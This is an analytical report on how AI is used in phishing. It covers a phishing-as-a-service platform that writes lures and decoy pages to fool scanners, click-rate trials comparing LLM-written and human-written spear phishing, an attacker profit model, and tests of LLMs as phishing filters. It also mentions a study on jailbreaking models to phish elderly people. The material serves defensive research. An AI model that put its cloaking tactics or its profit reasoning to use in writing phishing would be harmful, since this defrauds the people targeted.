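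Abnormal AI discovered Athena StealthRoute through a phishing campaign in August 2026. Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*, reports that the service's "AI Studio" has six functions. Five produce lures and related material for different audiences and pretexts. The sixth writes harmless-looking web pages, which the service can show to security scanners while sending victims to the phishing page. Athena StealthRoute doesn't steal logins or tokens itself, so customers have to connect it to another service that does.

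Criminals are using the platform. Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages at around 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October. It identified them by a distinctive pattern in their links, which appears whether the customer wrote the text, bought it in the platform's marketplace or generated it with AI, so the count doesn't show how many customers used AI Studio. The decoy pages might be better evidence, because the service deliberately shows them to scanners. Security companies can collect them in bulk and check whether they are copies of a few stock pages or newly written each time.

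## Trials on people: how much AI raises the success rate

Researchers who send their own test emails know how many people received each one and how many clicked. They can also send different emails to similar people to see which works better. Such trials can show whether AI-written lures, like those EvilTokens offered its customers, raise the success rate.

The results depend heavily on what the AI email is compared with. An AI email can easily beat a generic one and still do no better than one written by a skilled person. The results also depend on whether researchers count clicks or entered passwords, since many people click a link but don't enter a password.

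### The trial behind the 54% figure

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person or small group) on 101 people recruited around universities. They asked for each person's affiliation and field and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly split the participants into four groups and counted how many people in each group clicked.

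The first group got a spam text that the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it, and 12% clicked. The second got an email, written by human experts, that offered research assistant posts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, GPT-4o searched the web for each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the resulting profile, and 54% clicked. For the fourth group, the researchers could correct the AI's work before sending, and 56% clicked. Both models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best.

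Those percentages imply 3 clicks from 26 people, 13 from 24, 14 from 26 and 14 from 25. Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as "350% better than the control group", which compares 54% with 12%. The AI emails did no better than the human experts' emails. With groups this small, the true difference between the two could be about 28 percentage points in either direction, so the trial can't establish that they are equal. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025 also gives 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard attempts. The match suggests that Microsoft's figures come from these 101 volunteers rather than from its customers.

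The experts wrote one email that suited their audience and sent it to their whole group. It did as well as 26 individually researched emails, and a kit operator could add such an email to a template library without any AI. Much of the 42-point lead over the spam email probably came from a better story. But personal details did help with some people. About 40% of those in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

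*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the trial, reports that a formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who got those emails, 72% clicked, or 8 people. Among the 13 who got the email as intended, 5 clicked, or 38%. The AI may therefore have beaten the experts' intended email, but 13 people are too few to tell.

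Several of the same researchers ran a similar trial with 112 people a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 got 30–44% of recipients to click, while emails that followed a human method for making lures credible got 69–79%. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI has since caught up with human experts. But better models account for only part of the change, because the click rate for the human emails also fell, from at least 69% to 54%, and the AI in the later trial researched each target.

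### The profit model

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would earn from each kind of email:

profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × share of clicks that pay − cost per email) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The calculation subtracts an hourly wage because the attacker could have spent the time in an ordinary job. In the middle scenario, a successful attack brings in $136, 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attack, and the wage is the US average of $34.55. An AI email then earns $1.72 on average and costs five cents, while an expert email earns $1.73 and costs one cent.

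AI-written and expert-written emails earn almost the same amount each, so the difference in hourly profit comes from the time they take. Heiding and colleagues assume one minute of human work for an AI email and 30 minutes for an expert one. An attacker using AI can therefore send 60 emails an hour and earn about $66 more than the hourly wage, while an expert sends two and earns about $31 less than that wage.

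The researchers count 30 minutes of work for each expert email, but the experts in the trial didn't spend that long on each recipient. If the half hour covers all 24 recipients, the experts' loss of $31 becomes a gain of about $48, and with 30 recipients they would earn more than the AI. The researchers likewise count 15 minutes for every copy of the spam text. If 15 minutes covered the whole mailing, the spam would earn more than the AI at about 70 recipients. The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable also depends on counting 30 minutes for each expert email.

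Heiding and colleagues reply that a single expert-written email is "unlikely to produce good results for larger and more diverse audiences". That is reasonable, since an email offering a research post would interest few payroll clerks. But kits offer many templates to suit varied audiences, and EvilTokens came with 44 email themes.

The case for AI is stronger when measured by the return per recipient. Scripts can send either fixed texts or AI emails with almost no human time, so attackers are limited mainly by their supply of good addresses and unblocked sending accounts. In the middle scenario, each recipient of an AI email is worth $1.67 after costs, compared with 36 cents for the spam text. That would be a large gain if the trial's click rates held in real campaigns.

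The model's 2.35% conversion rate comes from legitimate online marketing. NRK's figures for Darcula, one stolen card for every 15 clicks, give a rate of nearly 7%, which would make every kind of phishing in the model more profitable. The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which EvilTokens' mailbox searches would speed up.

Building the AI tool took about 260 hours, which Heiding and colleagues value at $16,120. They estimate that an attacker in a low-wage country would have to email about 10,000 people to recover that cost in the middle scenario. A kit operator can spread the cost over many customers. It would come to $23 each if divided among the 700 addresses that paid EvilTokens.

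### GPT-4 against a communications professional

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives firmer evidence on fixed texts because its trial was much larger, with 9,129 employees of an American university, including student workers. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's own organisation, so the emails had internal addresses and bypassed the filters. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers lightly edited the human emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject and urgency. They then recorded who clicked and who went on to enter data.

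| Email | Clicked: human | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 clearly beat the professional only with the eclipse email. Each wrote one version of it, so GPT-4 may simply have produced one good email. Across all three emails, the share of recipients who entered data was 0.6 percentage points higher for GPT-4. Allowing for chance, the true difference lies between about 0.3 points in the professional's favour and 1.5 points in GPT-4's.

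The story in the email affected results far more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. People were about ten times as likely to enter data after a supervisor's request as after a job offer. Of the 1,541 employees sent the human-written request, 21.7% clicked, which is evidence that one text can work on a large and varied group. However, the request seemed to come from the recipient's own boss at a genuine internal address, which is a big advantage over most phishing.

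Forty-four percent of the people who clicked entered data. The internal addresses probably raised that share too. In a follow-up questionnaire, 34 of the people who had entered data rated the internal address as a reason for trusting the email, giving it an average of 4.77 out of 5.

Few kit customers write as well as a communications professional, and AI should help a poor writer more. The nearest test is a pilot on text messages, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-4 with novice student writers working under time pressure. Twenty-five people ranked 12 messages written for them and marked the point in the ranking at which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'. The difference is uncertain with so few people, and nobody was deciding in a real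 inbox. The pilot also didn't test people writing in a language they barely knew, which is where Darcula's automatic translation would help most.

### What individual research adds

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-personalised phishing emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Automated searches found public information about roughly half of them. Of these people, 3,310 got an email that small, freely available language models had written from a personal profile. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote individual emails to another 100, using the same kind of information and spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got one of two fixed texts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

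The click-through rate was 3.9% for the fixed texts, 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for the human-personalised ones. The researchers did not measure how many people would have entered a password.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but most people who got a fixed text had no public information online. Among the 600 or so who did, the average click rate was about 5.9%. Against this fairer baseline, AI personalisation somewhat less than doubled the click rate. Among the third of people with the longest profiles, it made almost no difference. The researchers found that the models used fewer details in the email when they had more to choose from.

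The human's rate of 24.2% is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that AI matched experts. One reason for the difference is that Heiding's experts wrote one email for a group, while this researcher wrote to each person individually. Another is that Czybik and colleagues used small models to write emails and profiles. The largest had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card, and in a side test ChatGPT produced better profiles. None of the trials described here tested a model released in 2026. Newer models could close much of the gap with the human, and may already have.

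The university had told its staff to expect phishing tests, which probably lowered the click rates. The researchers had also put their server on the spam filter's list of approved senders, which could have raised the rates. That may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on the attacks.

The AI emails cost about three cents each, including web searches. Heiding and colleagues put the AI cost at four cents. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) had already generated emails for more than 600 British members of parliament, at a few cents each at most, but did not send them.

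In Heiding's profit model, AI personalisation earns an attacker about 16 cents more per recipient than a fixed text at these lower click rates, compared with $1.31 more at the click rates of the 101-person trial. For an attacker who emails 10,000 people, the gain falls from about $13,000 to $1,600. That still covers more than three months of EvilTokens' $500 monthly fee, but the attacker must first find 10,000 people with enough public information to personalise the emails.

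### Which details help

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers phishing emails written by GPT-4o with varying amounts of personal detail and asked what they would do with each. The participants knew the emails were fake, and none of the emails were written by a human. When the emails included only the employer's name, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. Adding the recipient's own name, job title and duties raised this to about 36%, an increase that chance could explain. Adding a colleague and a shared project raised it to 43.0%, a clear increase over the employer-only emails.

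The participants had typed in the colleague and the project themselves, and an attacker would seldom find both through a web search. A stolen mailbox contains many such details, so AI personalisation may be more useful against the mailbox owner's contacts than against strangers. However, a third of the comments about personalisation were negative, often because the AI had got the person's work wrong. One participant became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

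Europol's point that AI helps fraudsters personalise their approaches is plausible in light of these results, but the gain depends on having accurate information.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link in at least one email. The researchers call them "compromised" but did not test whether they would have handed over data; the links led to a page explaining the study. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the result shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not whether it fools more of them than human-written phishing does.

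### AI as a filter

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether AI could detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms among 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Even a 1% rate would give staff more than 3,000 false alarms a day at the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, which delivered 30 million emails in 90 days.

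The detection rate also depends on the mix of emails. The researchers' own AI tool wrote 301 of the 363 emails, and Claude caught every one of those. Its ten misses were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public databases, of which it caught 81%. GPT-4o did far worse, flagging only 15% of the AI-written emails from the trial and wrongly flagging two of the 18 legitimate ones. Newer models may well do better, but their results would need checking against a much larger sample of legitimate emails.

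Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. That clue is missing when an attacker writes from a hijacked company mailbox, as EvilTokens' customers could.
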